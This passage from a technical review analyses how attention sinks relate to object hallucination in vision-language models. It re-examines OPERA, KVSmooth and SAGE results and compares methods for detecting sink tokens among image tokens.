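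Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image. About 30% of the hallucinated objects they counted appeared in only one response, and the rest in at least two. The responses were worded differently, so their columns probably differed too. The repetition therefore suggests that much of the cause lies in the image and in the objects the model tends to predict for such a scene.

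Chen and colleagues separated order from difficulty in another way, by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Hallucinations then came much earlier in the captions of LLaVA-1.5-13B, and both SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. This prompt would also be a good test of the column score. If columns cause hallucinations, the early hallucinations should still follow unusually strong columns, but if the link comes only from the order in which models usually describe things, it should disappear.

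### A fairer test of the association

Someone with access to a model's attention weights could test the association on ordinary captions as follows.

1. Generate captions and use CHAIR to label the first mention of each object as real or hallucinated. Leaving out repeated mentions matters because models repeat real objects more often.
2. For each object, calculate the strongest column among the tokens before it. Use only attention weights that the model had already computed when it chose the object.
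3. Record the object's position in the caption and its distance from the last punctuation mark or conjunction.
4. Compare real and hallucinated objects that are similar in both respects.

In the second step, it is easy to compute the column score with attention rows that come too late. In "there is a handbag", the model generates "handbag" from the hidden state of "a", so the attention row for "a" is the last one that can affect that word. Including the row for "handbag" would mean using information from after the error to predict it.

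Matching works well with a large number of captions. With fewer, a logistic regression can make the same adjustment:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + \beta_2 t_i + \beta_3 d_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that object $i$ is hallucinated, $c_i$ is the strength of the column, $t_i$ is the position and $d_i$ is the distance from punctuation or a conjunction. The summary-token hypothesis predicts that $\beta_1$ is clearly above zero. For $c_i$, the geometric mean of the weights is a better choice than OPERA's product. The effect of position may not be linear, so it is safer to divide position into bands. Objects in the same caption aren't independent, so the standard errors should allow for that.

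The regression also needs a separate term for each object type, because models hallucinate chairs and cars more often than giraffes. If models also tend to mention chairs in a particular kind of sentence, a regression without these terms could attribute an effect of the word to the column.

Comparing full stops that have strong columns with full stops that have weak ones would be especially informative. Both kinds end a sentence, so the comparison largely controls for grammar. If hallucinations are equally common after both, column strength doesn't help predict them once we know that a new sentence has begun. If they are more common after strong columns, it would still be unclear whether the column causes the error or both result from something else, such as the model's uncertainty about what to describe next.

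### Real and hallucinated objects get similar attention

The summary-token hypothesis also predicts that the model attends little to the image when it invents an object. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 COCO images. Object words attended to the image most in layers 20 to 27, and in those layers total attention to the image was about the same for real and hallucinated objects. They report the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and Qwen2-VL-7B in the supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths*.

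*HaloProbe* also found little difference when it compared objects at equal positions in the caption. *IKOD* did find 0.1% to 9.7% lower average attention to the image for hallucinated objects, but those objects also came later in the caption, where attention to the image is lower for every kind of word.

Two objects can have equal attention totals even if only one of them can be decoded from the patches that received the attention. Wang and colleagues took the image patches that each object word attended to most and applied the logit lens, which uses the model's output layer to turn an intermediate hidden state into a word. For a real suitcase, the patches gave words such as "suit" and "lug". For a hallucinated cell phone, they didn't give "cell phone" or anything like it. A detector based on this check reached an F1 of 0.79, against 0.68 for SVAR.

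Wang and colleagues then masked the most-attended patches and had the model describe the image again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. They attribute these to unclear parts of the image, such as a dark rectangle that looks like a phone, and the remaining third to expectations about the scene, such as a microwave in a kitchen. The objects that persisted resemble the "cars" that Huang and colleagues trace to an earlier mention of a road. The two-to-one ratio is uncertain, because a new description can leave an object out for many reasons. Masking the same number of random patches would show how often objects disappear for other reasons.

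Studies disagree somewhat about how the attention spreads over the image. Zheng and colleagues found that attention maps for hallucinated objects were more scattered than maps for real objects, and that within a caption they resembled each other more. Wang and colleagues describe the maps for both real and hallucinated objects as focused on particular regions. Visual sinks may partly explain these findings. If every object word sends much of its attention to the same few background patches, the maps will look alike unless the word for a real object also attends to that object's region. Total attention to the image includes these patches, so it can be equal for two object words even when only one attends to anything relevant.

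Other measures of the attention map do no better. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* tested three models on more than 50,000 samples and found almost no correlation ($R \approx 0.001$) between the spatial structure of their attention and whether the answer was correct. Agreement between several sampled answers predicted correctness much better, with a correlation of 0.429.

### How much the earlier text matters

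A further prediction of the summary-token hypothesis is that hallucinated words depend too much on the text before them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, report the opposite. They argue that attention weights alone look much the same for correct and hallucinated words, so they multiplied each weight by its gradient:

$$S = \left| A \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} \right|$$

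$A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss for the word in question, so the gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. The product of weight and gradient, called saliency, is large when a weight is both large and important for the prediction. In Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, correct words had high saliency towards the recent text, but this saliency dropped sharply for hallucinated words. In one caption, the correct word "wallpaper" had strong links to earlier words, while the wrong word "blue" had weak ones.

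Zhang and colleagues conclude that hallucination comes from forgetting the context. Their method, which increases attention to the most recent tokens, lowered the CHAIR_S of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.0 to 38.4, compared with 45.2 for OPERA. OPERA penalizes attention that concentrates on one token, while this method strengthens attention to all recent tokens equally, so the two aren't exact opposites. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucination comes from relying too much on recent text.

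Position could also affect this finding. To score a word, Zhang and colleagues average its saliency over all the caption tokens before it. Saliency is usually highest for recent tokens and fades with distance, so the average for a later word includes more small values. If a word's total saliency is 1, the average is 0.05 after twenty tokens and 0.0125 after eighty. Hallucinated words tend to come later, so they would get lower scores even if they depended on recent text just as much. To rule this out, hallucinated words would have to be compared with correct words at similar positions.

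If the finding holds up under that check, it would fit the sink explanation better than the summary explanation. PAS shows that models tend to attend more to earlier text when they generate hallucinated objects. Low saliency would mean that this attention has little influence on the choice of word, as we would expect if much of it went to tokens that contribute almost nothing.

*Taming the Phantom* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure on LLaVA-1.5-7B and reports that, in examples with hallucination, a few text tokens had several times more influence on the image tokens than other image tokens did. These text tokens must be in the system prompt and can't be full stops in the caption, because image tokens can attend only to earlier tokens and the system prompt is the only text before the image in LLaVA-1.5. The result comes from plots of examples and concerns at most sinks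 in the prompt, although it seems at first to support the opposite view.

### Making sinks stronger on purpose

*Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) reports that adversarial images built to strengthen attention sinks raised the number of hallucinated sentences by up to 10.90%. This is evidence that counting can't provide, because the researchers changed the images and hallucination increased. It shows that sinks can be involved in hallucination, but not that they cause the errors models make on ordinary photographs. The altered images may also change how the model represents the objects in them, and that alone could produce more errors.

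## Penalizing the columns while text is generated

OPERA uses the column score to choose between possible continuations of a caption, without changing the model's attention. If a column persists, OPERA deletes recent text and generates a replacement. Huang and colleagues developed it on four 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so its results are now mostly of historical interest, but later papers still use it as a baseline.

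### Subtracting the score from the logits

OPERA builds on beam search, which keeps several partial captions, called beams, instead of one. At each step, beam search extends every beam with its most probable next tokens and keeps the sequences with the highest total log-probability. With five beams and five candidate tokens for each, OPERA compares 25 continuations at every step.

It runs each candidate through the model to get that token's row of attention weights, recalculates the column score with the new row included, and subtracts the result from the candidate's logit (the model's score for a token before the softmax):

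$$p(y) = \text{softmax}\left[\,z_y - \alpha\,\phi_y\,\right]$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of candidate $y$, $\phi_y$ is the column score of the window that ends with $y$, and $\alpha$ is the penalty weight, set to 1 by default. Tokens outside the candidate set can't be chosen, so the penalty can't push the model towards an absurd word.

Suppose the caption has reached ". There are two", where the full stop's column scored 180 in the earlier example. The candidate "cars" has a logit of 12 and gives the full stop a weight of 0.06, while "people" has a logit of 11 and gives it 0.02. After scaling by 50, these weights multiply the column's score by 3 and by 1, giving 540 and 180. Subtracting these scores from the logits leaves −528 for "cars" and −169 for "people". OPERA therefore ranks "people" higher because it attends less to the full stop, without checking whether the image shows people or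 cars.

### Going back to the summary token

The penalty often comes too late, because all five beams may contain the same invented object by the time a column is visible. To address this, OPERA goes back to the summary token and regenerates the text after it.

At each step, OPERA records which token has the highest-scoring column. If the same token leads at 15 or more of the recent steps (the threshold $r$), OPERA deletes everything after that token and picks a different next token from the candidates. Huang and colleagues count how often a column leads, instead of setting a limit on its score, because scores vary widely between models. To avoid endless loops, OPERA rolls back to the same token at most five times, then goes back one token further. Successive rollbacks also can't move to earlier and earlier positions.

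In the skateboard caption, the invented sentence "Additionally, there are two cars parked in the area" is about eleven tokens long. If the preceding full stop has the highest column score for 15 steps, the model has finished this sentence and begun another before OPERA rolls back. The rollback removes the whole sentence and rules out "Additionally" as the next token, but "cars" can still appear in a sentence that starts differently. Huang and colleagues think the column formed because the first few tokens after the full stop relied on it too much, so they expect the new text to be better.

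A full stop that is only an attention sink could also have the highest column score for 15 steps, and rollback would then delete correct sentences as readily as wrong ones. To check for this, anyone running OPERA should log the deleted text and count the real and invented objects in it.

### Results on the 2023 models

The main test used 500 COCO images, a prompt asking for a detailed description, and a 512-token limit. The table combines the main CHAIR_S results with the ablation in Huang and colleagues' supplement, which tests the penalty and rollback separately.

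| Decoding | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 58.8 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 55.8 |
| Beam search | 55.6 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Beam search with rollback only | 50.0 | 27.3 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Beam search with penalty only | 48.2 | 27.4 | 45.2 | 41.8 |
| OPERA (both) | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA improves on beam search by 4.2 points, but beam search is itself 3.8 points worse than greedy decoding, so the net gain over greedy decoding is 0.4 points, or two captions out of 500. On Shikra, beam search already helps, and OPERA lowers the score by another 14.2 points.

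The results for CHAIR_I are different. On LLaVA-1.5, it falls from 14.7 with greedy decoding to 13.9 with beam search and 12.8 with OPERA, so both steps help. On InstructBLIP, it falls from 23.7 to 15.8 and then 14.2, so most of the improvement comes from beam search. On MiniGPT-4, beam search and OPERA both score 9.5. Comparing OPERA only with greedy decoding would attribute the effect of beam search to OPERA.

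In the ablation, each component lowers CHAIR_S on every model. The penalty lowers it more than rollback does, except on MiniGPT-4, where the two are about equal. Some of the differences are too small to interpret. A CHAIR_S of 45% on 500 captions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a difference of one or two points means little even though comparing methods on the same images is more precise than that. The ablation also includes scores such as 27.3, which 500 captions cannot produce because each caption changes the score by 0.2 points. Some runs must therefore have used a different number of captions.

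Rolling back sooner doesn't reliably help. On InstructBLIP, CHAIR_S is 52.0 when five leading steps are enough to trigger a rollback and 41.8 when it takes 25. The 52.0 is worse than the 48.2 from the penalty without rollback. On LLaVA-1.5, the threshold makes almost no difference, with scores between 44.6 and 45.6.

Huang and colleagues also tested captions limited to 64 tokens. On LLaVA-1.5, beam search scored 18.8 and OPERA 14.2, a relative reduction of 24%, compared with 9% for long captions. The relative reduction was also larger for short captions on InstructBLIP and Shikra. This doesn't fit well with the idea that errors build up from one summary token to the next, because 64 tokens leave room for only a few sentences. The reward for attending to the image during the first ten tokens, which *Verb Mirage* found in the code, might explain part of the difference, because ten tokens are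 a much larger share of a short caption.

### Does the penalty work as a veto?

On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S is 46.4 whether the penalty's weight $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 10. This suggests that the penalty isn't graded, because the weight of a graded penalty would matter a great deal.

The arithmetic of the column score suggests why. In the example above, "cars" leads by 1 logit and its column score is 360 higher, so "people" wins at any $\alpha$ above about 0.003. Once a column is strong, the penalty is far larger than any realistic difference between logits, so OPERA picks the candidate with the lowest column score and practically ignores the model's probabilities. When a column is weak, the penalty is close to zero and has no effect.

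The weight $\alpha$ therefore mainly affects when the penalty takes over. If each new token triples a column's score, the score grows a hundredfold in about four tokens, so raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10 makes the penalty take over about four tokens earlier.

The other models partly support this reading. A graded penalty should do little more than rollback alone at $\alpha = 0.1$. On Shikra, however, CHAIR_S is 46.8 with rollback alone, 40.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 36.2 at $\alpha = 1$, so a tenth of the penalty achieves about 60% of the improvement seen at $\alpha = 1$. On InstructBLIP it achieves about two thirds.

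On LLaVA-1.5, the penalty may simply add nothing measurable once rollback is in use, since rollback alone also scores 46.4. The default setting scores 44.6 and $\alpha = 5$ scores 47.6, a pattern that random variation could produce.

The effect of changing the number of candidates is another clue to how strong the penalty is. The eighth most probable token usually has a much lower logit than the first, so a moderate penalty should rarely cause it to be selected, while a veto often would. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of candidates per beam from two to eight, CHAIR_S rose from 41.2 to 49.0 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 43.8 to 49.6 on InstructBLIP, but fell from 43.0 to 33.3 on Shikra. The less probable candidates clearly affect the captions, but this doesn't prove that the penalty is responsible, since rollback also draws on the larger set.

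The function to inspect is `opera_decoding`, which Huang and colleagues placed in the `generation/utils.py` file of their modified transformers package. Two checks would largely settle the question:

- Log each candidate's logit and its penalty just before the subtraction. If the differences between penalties are usually either far below 1 or far above 10, the penalty works as a switch.
- See whether the softmax covers all 25 candidates or only the five in each beam. In the second case, any penalty shared by a beam's five candidates cancels out, so a beam in which every candidate continues the column loses nothing to the other beams.

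The instructions for the code also recommend a faster setting, with one candidate per beam and a rollback threshold of 25. Each beam then has no alternative token for the penalty to favor. The published ablation starts at two candidates, so it doesn't show how well this setting works.

### Shorter captions and short answers

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 check captions against detailed human descriptions. OPERA reduced the share of hallucinated sentences by about 30% compared with greedy decoding. Its captions were slightly shorter, which the researchers attribute to the removal of invented content.

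Rollback could also shorten captions by making the model more likely to end them after a full stop. The token that ends the caption is already a likely candidate there, and ruling out the word the model chose first raises that token's probability. OPERA stopped MiniGPT-4 from repeating its sentence about the oven in this way, leaving a one-sentence caption. If the same thing happens in ordinary captions, some of the improvement in CHAIR comes from stopping early.

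The published examples suggest that OPERA also elaborates on objects already mentioned instead of adding new ones. In one, beam search on LLaVA-1.5 describes a bowl of bananas, nuts and oatmeal, then adds a bottle, a cup and a book on the table. OPERA's caption instead says more about the bananas. In another, beam search mentions surfers in the background, while OPERA says more about the waves. Elaborating in this way helps avoid inventing objects, but it can also leave out real ones. To show whether a method omits real objects as well as invented ones, an evaluation needs to report recall (the share of real objects that the caption mentions) or F1.

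On POPE, where answers are too short for columns to form properly, LLaVA-1.5's F1 is 82.2 with greedy decoding, 84.9 with beam search and 85.4 with OPERA. Beam search therefore accounts for most of OPERA's gain over greedy decoding. The remaining half point is doubtful because OPERA's two sets of published results differ by about as much. The paper reports 85.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 84.8 for InstructBLIP, while the results published with the code average 85.7 and 85.4.

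Huang and colleagues name two kinds of error that OPERA often can't correct. One comes from associations so strong that the candidates include no good alternative, as when "road" leads to "cars". The other comes from poor perception, as when a low-resolution object looks like something else. If Wang and colleagues are right that about two thirds of invented objects come from unclear parts of the image, the second kind is the larger problem.

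### What OPERA costs, and how it does in other papers

OPERA needs a lot of computing time, though Huang and colleagues call it a nearly free lunch because it needs no training or extra data. On LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues measured 34.6 seconds per caption with OPERA, compared with 3.4 seconds for ordinary decoding. OPERA also used a third more memory. Some of this overhead comes from beam search, and some from running every candidate through the model.

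Two later papers reran OPERA as a baseline. The table gives each paper's CHAIR_S score for OPERA and, where available, for ordinary decoding. Shukla and Kira averaged their scores over limits of 256 and 512 tokens, while the others used 512.

| Paper and method | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra | Qwen2-VL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, greedy | 58.8 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 55.8 | – |
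| Huang and colleagues, OPERA | 46.4 | 26.2 | 44.6 | 36.2 | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, greedy | 61.4 | 31.8 | 41.8 | – | – |
| Jiang and colleagues, OPERA | 68.0 | 27.4 | 44.2 | – | – |
| Shukla and Kira, OPERA | 46.7 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 37.2 | 23.7 |

On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA scores between 44.2 and 45.2 in all three papers. The baseline's score varies more, so OPERA looks slightly helpful in its own paper and harmful in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. In that comparison, though, OPERA's captions had a higher F1 than the baseline's (78.6 against 77.5), so OPERA was probably not just mentioning fewer objects.

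The InstructBLIP results are much harder to reconcile, because OPERA's scores differ by more than 21 points even though the greedy scores are similar. The user has to supply the positions of the image and the response, so a wrong setting could cause this. A paper's claim to beat OPERA on InstructBLIP means little unless its OPERA score is close to the original.

Qwen2-VL-7B, from 2024, is the only newer model in the table. OPERA scored 23.7 on it, the second worst of the seven methods that Shukla and Kira compared. They don't report a score for ordinary decoding on this model, so their comparison can't show whether OPERA reduces its hallucinations.

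### Methods that change the attention itself

Wei and Zhang's DOPRA is the closest method to OPERA. Shukla and Kira describe it as a refinement with weighted penalties and redistribution by layer. Its penalty still affects which token the model chooses, but it also uses earlier layers, which addresses the objection that OPERA uses only the last one.

Three methods from 2025 change attention before the model predicts the next word:

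- TAME, introduced in *Intervening Anchor Token*, rescales the variance of queries and keys. By Jiang and colleagues' account, it does this because extreme eigenvalues make the model attend too heavily to a few tokens.
- FarSight reserves some attention for future context, which leaves less for the sinks.
- AttnReal, from *Attention Reallocation*, takes attention from text sinks and gives it to the image.

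TAME's kind of rescaling weakens a column without favouring the image, whereas AttnReal controls where the weight goes. In the first section, scores of 4 and 1.8 gave weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. Halving both scores changes the weights to about 0.75 and 0.25, so the second token gains weight whether it is an image patch or a word. Neither method needs several beams or has to delete text, so both should avoid the largest sources of OPERA's extra computation.

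### KVSmooth

KVSmooth changes the key and value vectors that later tokens read. After the model has processed a generated token, the method replaces the token's key with a weighted average of that key and the preceding token's, and does the same for the value:

$$\hat{K}_t = (1-\lambda_t)K_t + \lambda_t \hat{K}_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{V}_t = (1-\lambda_t)V_t + \lambda_t \hat{V}_{t-1}$$

The preceding vectors have already been through the same step, so each token's vector includes contributions from many earlier ones, which shrink with distance. Jiang and colleagues justify this by assuming that hidden states should change gradually from token to token. Under that assumption, and with normally distributed noise, a weighted average is the best estimate of the true state.

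The weight $\lambda_t$ depends on a variance they can't measure, so the assumption doesn't determine it. They set it from the entropy of the token's attention row instead. They rank this entropy among those of the last 15 tokens and smooth high-entropy tokens more, since they expect those tokens to become sinks. They limit $\lambda_t$ to within 0.2 of a reference value they choose for each model.

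For LLaVA-1.5 the reference value is 0.9, so $\lambda_t$ can't fall below 0.7. About three quarters of the possible ranks give exactly this minimum, and the highest rank gives 0.93. Even an ordinary word keeps only 30% of its own key and value, and the most sink-like tokens keep 7%. KVSmooth therefore strongly changes the keys and values of all the generated text, and changes those of suspected sinks even more.

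The method lowered the CHAIR_S of LLaVA-1.5 from 41.8 to 18.2 while F1 rose from 77.5 to 79.2, so it did not reduce hallucination by leaving out real objects. It slowed captioning by only about 7%. CHAIR_S fell from 31.8 to 17.0 on MiniGPT-4 and from 61.4 to 42.2 on InstructBLIP. Results on AMBER, another test of image descriptions, were less consistent. For MiniGPT-4, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 65.3% to 39.6%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 15.3% to 17.8%.

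To test whether targeting high-entropy tokens matters, Jiang and colleagues replaced the varying $\lambda_t$ with a constant, which gave a CHAIR_S of 36.2 on LLaVA-1.5. But they chose the constant with the best F1, and it may have smoothed the text less overall than the full method did. If all ranks are equally common, the full method's average $\lambda_t$ is about 0.74, so a constant of 0.74 would be a fairer comparison.

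Smoothing only the keys gave a CHAIR_S of 35.6 on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 18.2 for smoothing both keys and values. On InstructBLIP, smoothing only the keys raised CHAIR_S from 61.4 to 73.2. Much of KVSmooth's benefit seems to come from smoothing the values, which changes what the generated tokens pass on, and reduced attention to sinks can't explain the benefit alone.

### SAGE

SAGE uses sinks as moments to check the caption. Whenever the model writes a punctuation mark or conjunction on the method's list, SAGE takes these steps:

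1. It extracts the nouns, adjectives and compound noun phrases written since the last such token.
2. It maps the sink token's attention to the image in the middle layers, using the head that attends most to the image.
3. It uses Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, to find the image regions that most influenced the extracted words.
4. It divides the overlap of the two maps by their combined area. Above 0.5, it sharpens attention to the image, and below 0.5 it spreads that attention more widely.

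Unlike OPERA, SAGE compares the text with the image before intervening. This comparison seems essential to its results, since CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5 rises from 21.3 to 47.4 without Grad-CAM.

Anyone implementing SAGE will need to resolve two ambiguities. Shukla and Kira define $\alpha_1 > 1$ as the factor that sharpens attention and $\alpha_2 < 1$ as the one that spreads it, but their settings for LLaVA-1.5 are $\alpha_1 = 0.6$ and $\alpha_2 = 1.8$. The names must be reversed in one place. They also describe the operation as multiplying attention weights by a constant, which would leave the ratios between the weights of image patches unchanged. The factor can sharpen or spread attention only if it multiplies the scores before the softmax. For two patches with scores of 2 and 1, a factor of 1.8 raises the ratio of their weights from 2.7 to 6.0, and a factor of 0.6 lowers it to 1.8.

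The ablation of the two factors has a related problem, because Shukla and Kira switch a factor off by setting it to 0, although the neutral value for a multiplier is 1. This gave LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR_S of 55 to 59, worse than ordinary decoding in the other papers. Another of their settings uses the neutral 1.0 for the sharpening factor and 0.8 for the spreading factor, and it scored 38.2. Spreading attention may therefore help by itself, contrary to what the ablation suggests.

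Shukla and Kira report that SAGE improves on the best competing method for each model and metric by a relative average of 10.65% on MSCOCO and 7.19% on AMBER. These averages count some losses as gains. On Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, SAGE's CHAIR_S is worse than the best competitor's (21.1 against 20.1), but the average includes the difference as a 4.9% improvement. With the correct signs, the MSCOCO average is about 7.6%. The printed AMBER figures also understate one of SAGE's gains, and recalculating all ten from the scores gives an average of about 6.1%. SAGE still has the lowest CHAIR_S on LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and InstructBLIP, but not on Qwen2-VL-7B, the newest model.

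The main CHAIR_S score on LLaVA-1.5 is also uncertain. It is 21.3, averaged over limits of 256 and 512 tokens, but the ablation reports 29.7 with the same settings and a limit of 512. If both came from the same captions, the score at 256 tokens would have to be 12.9, yet LLaVA-1.5 usually finishes its description well before 256 tokens, so the limit should make little difference. The ablation may have used the 200 images on which Shukla and Kira tuned their settings, but even then a gap of 8.4 points would be unusual.

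They report that SAGE adds 10.8% to decoding time, of which Grad-CAM accounts for 7.6 percentage points. This seems low, since a sink occurs every six or seven words and the method has to trace gradients back through the language model for every extracted word. The added time will depend on how many words the method extracts from each phrase.

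## Finding the image tokens that absorb attention

OPERA and the methods that followed it look for sinks in the generated text, where a full stop or a comma is easy to recognise. Sinks among the image tokens are harder to find because their positions change from image to image, and although they usually lie on plain background, most background patches aren't sinks. Researchers have looked for them using the token's norm when it leaves the vision encoder, a few very large values in its hidden state, the direction of its key, and the words its hidden states decode to. These detectors often pick different tokens, and a threshold that works on LLaVA-1.5 can select nearly all the image tokens in a newer model.

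### Defining a sink by its attention

To check a detector, a researcher first needs a definition that uses attention alone. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, average the attention that each image token receives over all heads in a layer and all tokens of the question. If $a_j$ is that average for image token $j$, the token's share of the attention within the image is

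$$r_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_{m \in \text{image}} a_m}$$

If attention were split evenly among $n$ image tokens, each would get a share of $1/n$. The researchers count a token as a visual sink if it gets at least 100 times that share and lies outside the object the question asks about. For the second condition, they used the boxes drawn around each object in V\*, a set of questions about small details in large photographs.

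*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a token to receive 30% of the in-image attention in at least one of the deeper layers. The two definitions can disagree because the first depends on the number of image tokens. Qwen3-VL turns a V\* photograph into about 3,300 tokens, so a token needs only 3% of the attention to count as a sink under the first definition. With the 576 tokens of LLaVA-1.5, it needs 17%. With the 32 tokens of InstructBLIP, it would need more than 300%, so that model can't have sinks under the first definition.

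A sink should also stay in place when the prompt changes. *Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis for Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Decoders* (2026) compares attention maps for three prompts. The early and final layers attended to nearly the same image regions each time, while attention in the middle layers changed more with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues replaced each question with a generic prompt and found that the two sets of late-layer sinks overlapped by 73% to 92%. Some of this stability arises because image tokens come before the question and can't attend to it, so their keys and hidden states are the same for every question.

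In the larger Qwen3-based models, sinks appear about halfway through the network, remain until the second-to-last layer and then disappear. A method that reads only the last layer, as OPERA does, would miss them.

### Norm at the encoder's output

The simplest detector checks whether the norm $\|v_j\|$ of a token's vision encoder output $v_j$ exceeds a threshold. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 100 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most tokens had norms below 60, and typically three to five per image were above 100. During generation, the language model gave these encoder sinks about seven times as much attention as other image tokens.

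In a larger sample of 1,000 image-question pairs, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average and an ordinary image token 0.15%. These must be shares of the attention within the image, since 576 tokens at 0.15% add up to about 86%. The encoder sinks in an image together hold only about 3% to 6% of that attention, and each gets about 6.5 times what it would if attention were spread evenly. This is far below the factor of 100 that Zhang and colleagues require, although values in particular heads or layers could be much higher than the average.

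This detector can't find sinks that form inside the language model, and it misses encoder artifacts with a low norm. Its threshold depends on the encoder and is partly a matter of choice. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 75 for the last layer of CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

### Large values in fixed dimensions

Kang and colleagues look for massive activations inside the language model. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ dimensions, they calculate

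$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m^2}}$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}$ contains the dimensions in which the base language model's text sink has massive activations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. The score's denominator is the root mean square of the whole hidden state. A token counts as a sink in a layer if its hidden state entering that layer scores at least 20. Some tokens above the threshold get little attention, but Kang and colleagues ignore this because such tokens contribute little.

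Kang's score will tend to miss encoder sinks. Luo and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, these sinks have their largest values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, which stand out only after multimodal training. A method that uses the score to move attention from sinks to the rest of the image may therefore give some of that attention to encoder sinks.

The threshold of 20 also doesn't transfer to other models. Ngnawé and colleagues tested it on 25 vision-language models, using 300 COCO images for each. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it selected 1.3% of the image tokens, or about seven per image. In 21 models, it selected 83% to 100% of them, because nearly every image token has a raised value in the relevant dimension. In two others, it selected none.

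Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the score can't exceed $\sqrt{D}$. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, all with a value of 1 except the sink dimension. If the sink dimension has a value of 30, the score is 27. If it has a value of 1,000, the score is 64, the maximum, so an activation 33 times as large only slightly more than doubles the score. The scores also overlap between models. A token with a massive activation in Qwen2.5-VL-32B typically scores 47, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B has no massive activations on its image tokens, yet some of its tokens score up to 86.

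Ngnawé and colleagues get better results with Sun and colleagues' original criterion for massive activations. The largest value must be at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude over all tokens and dimensions in the layer. Ten of the 25 models had image tokens that met this criterion. In nine of them, about 97% of the runs with such a token also had an attention sink, compared with under 1% of the other runs. In the tenth, Molmo2-8B, only 24% to 34% of the runs with such a token had a sink.

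LLaVA-1.5-7B is one of the fifteen models without massive activations on image tokens, but it came close to having them. On 294 of the 300 images, its largest value was 500 to 1,000 times the median. Its most-attended image token typically got 7% of the in-image attention, about 40 times an even share. The model therefore has unusual image tokens, but they draw too little attention to count as sinks under either attention-based definition. This matters because much of the work on hallucination and sinks relies on LLaVA-1.5.

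When Ngnawé and colleagues switched between two implementations of the same attention calculation, up to 35 of 200 runs gained or lost a massive activation. Fast implementations usually don't return attention weights, so a researcher may well read the weights with one implementation and run the main experiment with another.

Large activations often occur with attention sinks, but they are not the same thing. According to *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, a study of text-only models, the two occur together mainly because of where the architecture places its normalization step, and changing that step separates them.

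### Keys that point the same way as the text sink's

Zhang and colleagues compare the tokens' keys directly. If $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_{t^*}$ the key of the text sink and $\bar{k}$ the mean key of the image tokens, their score is

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar{k})\cdot(k_{t^*}-\bar{k})}{\|k_j-\bar{k}\|\,\|k_{t^*}-\bar{k}\|}$$

They calculate this for each head that has its own keys and average the results. The text sink is the text token that receives the most attention from the question in a middle layer. It is the first token in the Qwen3 and Mistral models but a line break in the system prompt in InternVL3-8B, so it is worth checking which token it is in each model.

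Subtracting the mean image key removes what the image keys have in common. Suppose the mean is (3, 1) and the text sink's key is (0, 5). An ordinary image token with the key (4, 2) has a cosine of 0.45 with the text sink, which suggests moderate similarity. After the mean is subtracted from both keys, the cosine falls to 0.14. A token with the key (0.6, 4.2) scores 1.0 after subtraction and is a likely sink.

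Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors on ten models. Seven had strong sinks, meaning that sinks held more than 15% of the in-image attention in their strongest layer. The table gives the AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, for telling sinks from other image tokens.

| Model | Centred key cosine | Plain key cosine | Hidden-state norm | Small value norm | Small key norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
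| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .99 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 | .99 |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | .93 | .40 | .68 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.00 | .99 | .44 | .56 | .49 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | .99 | .94 | .25 | .08 | .55 |

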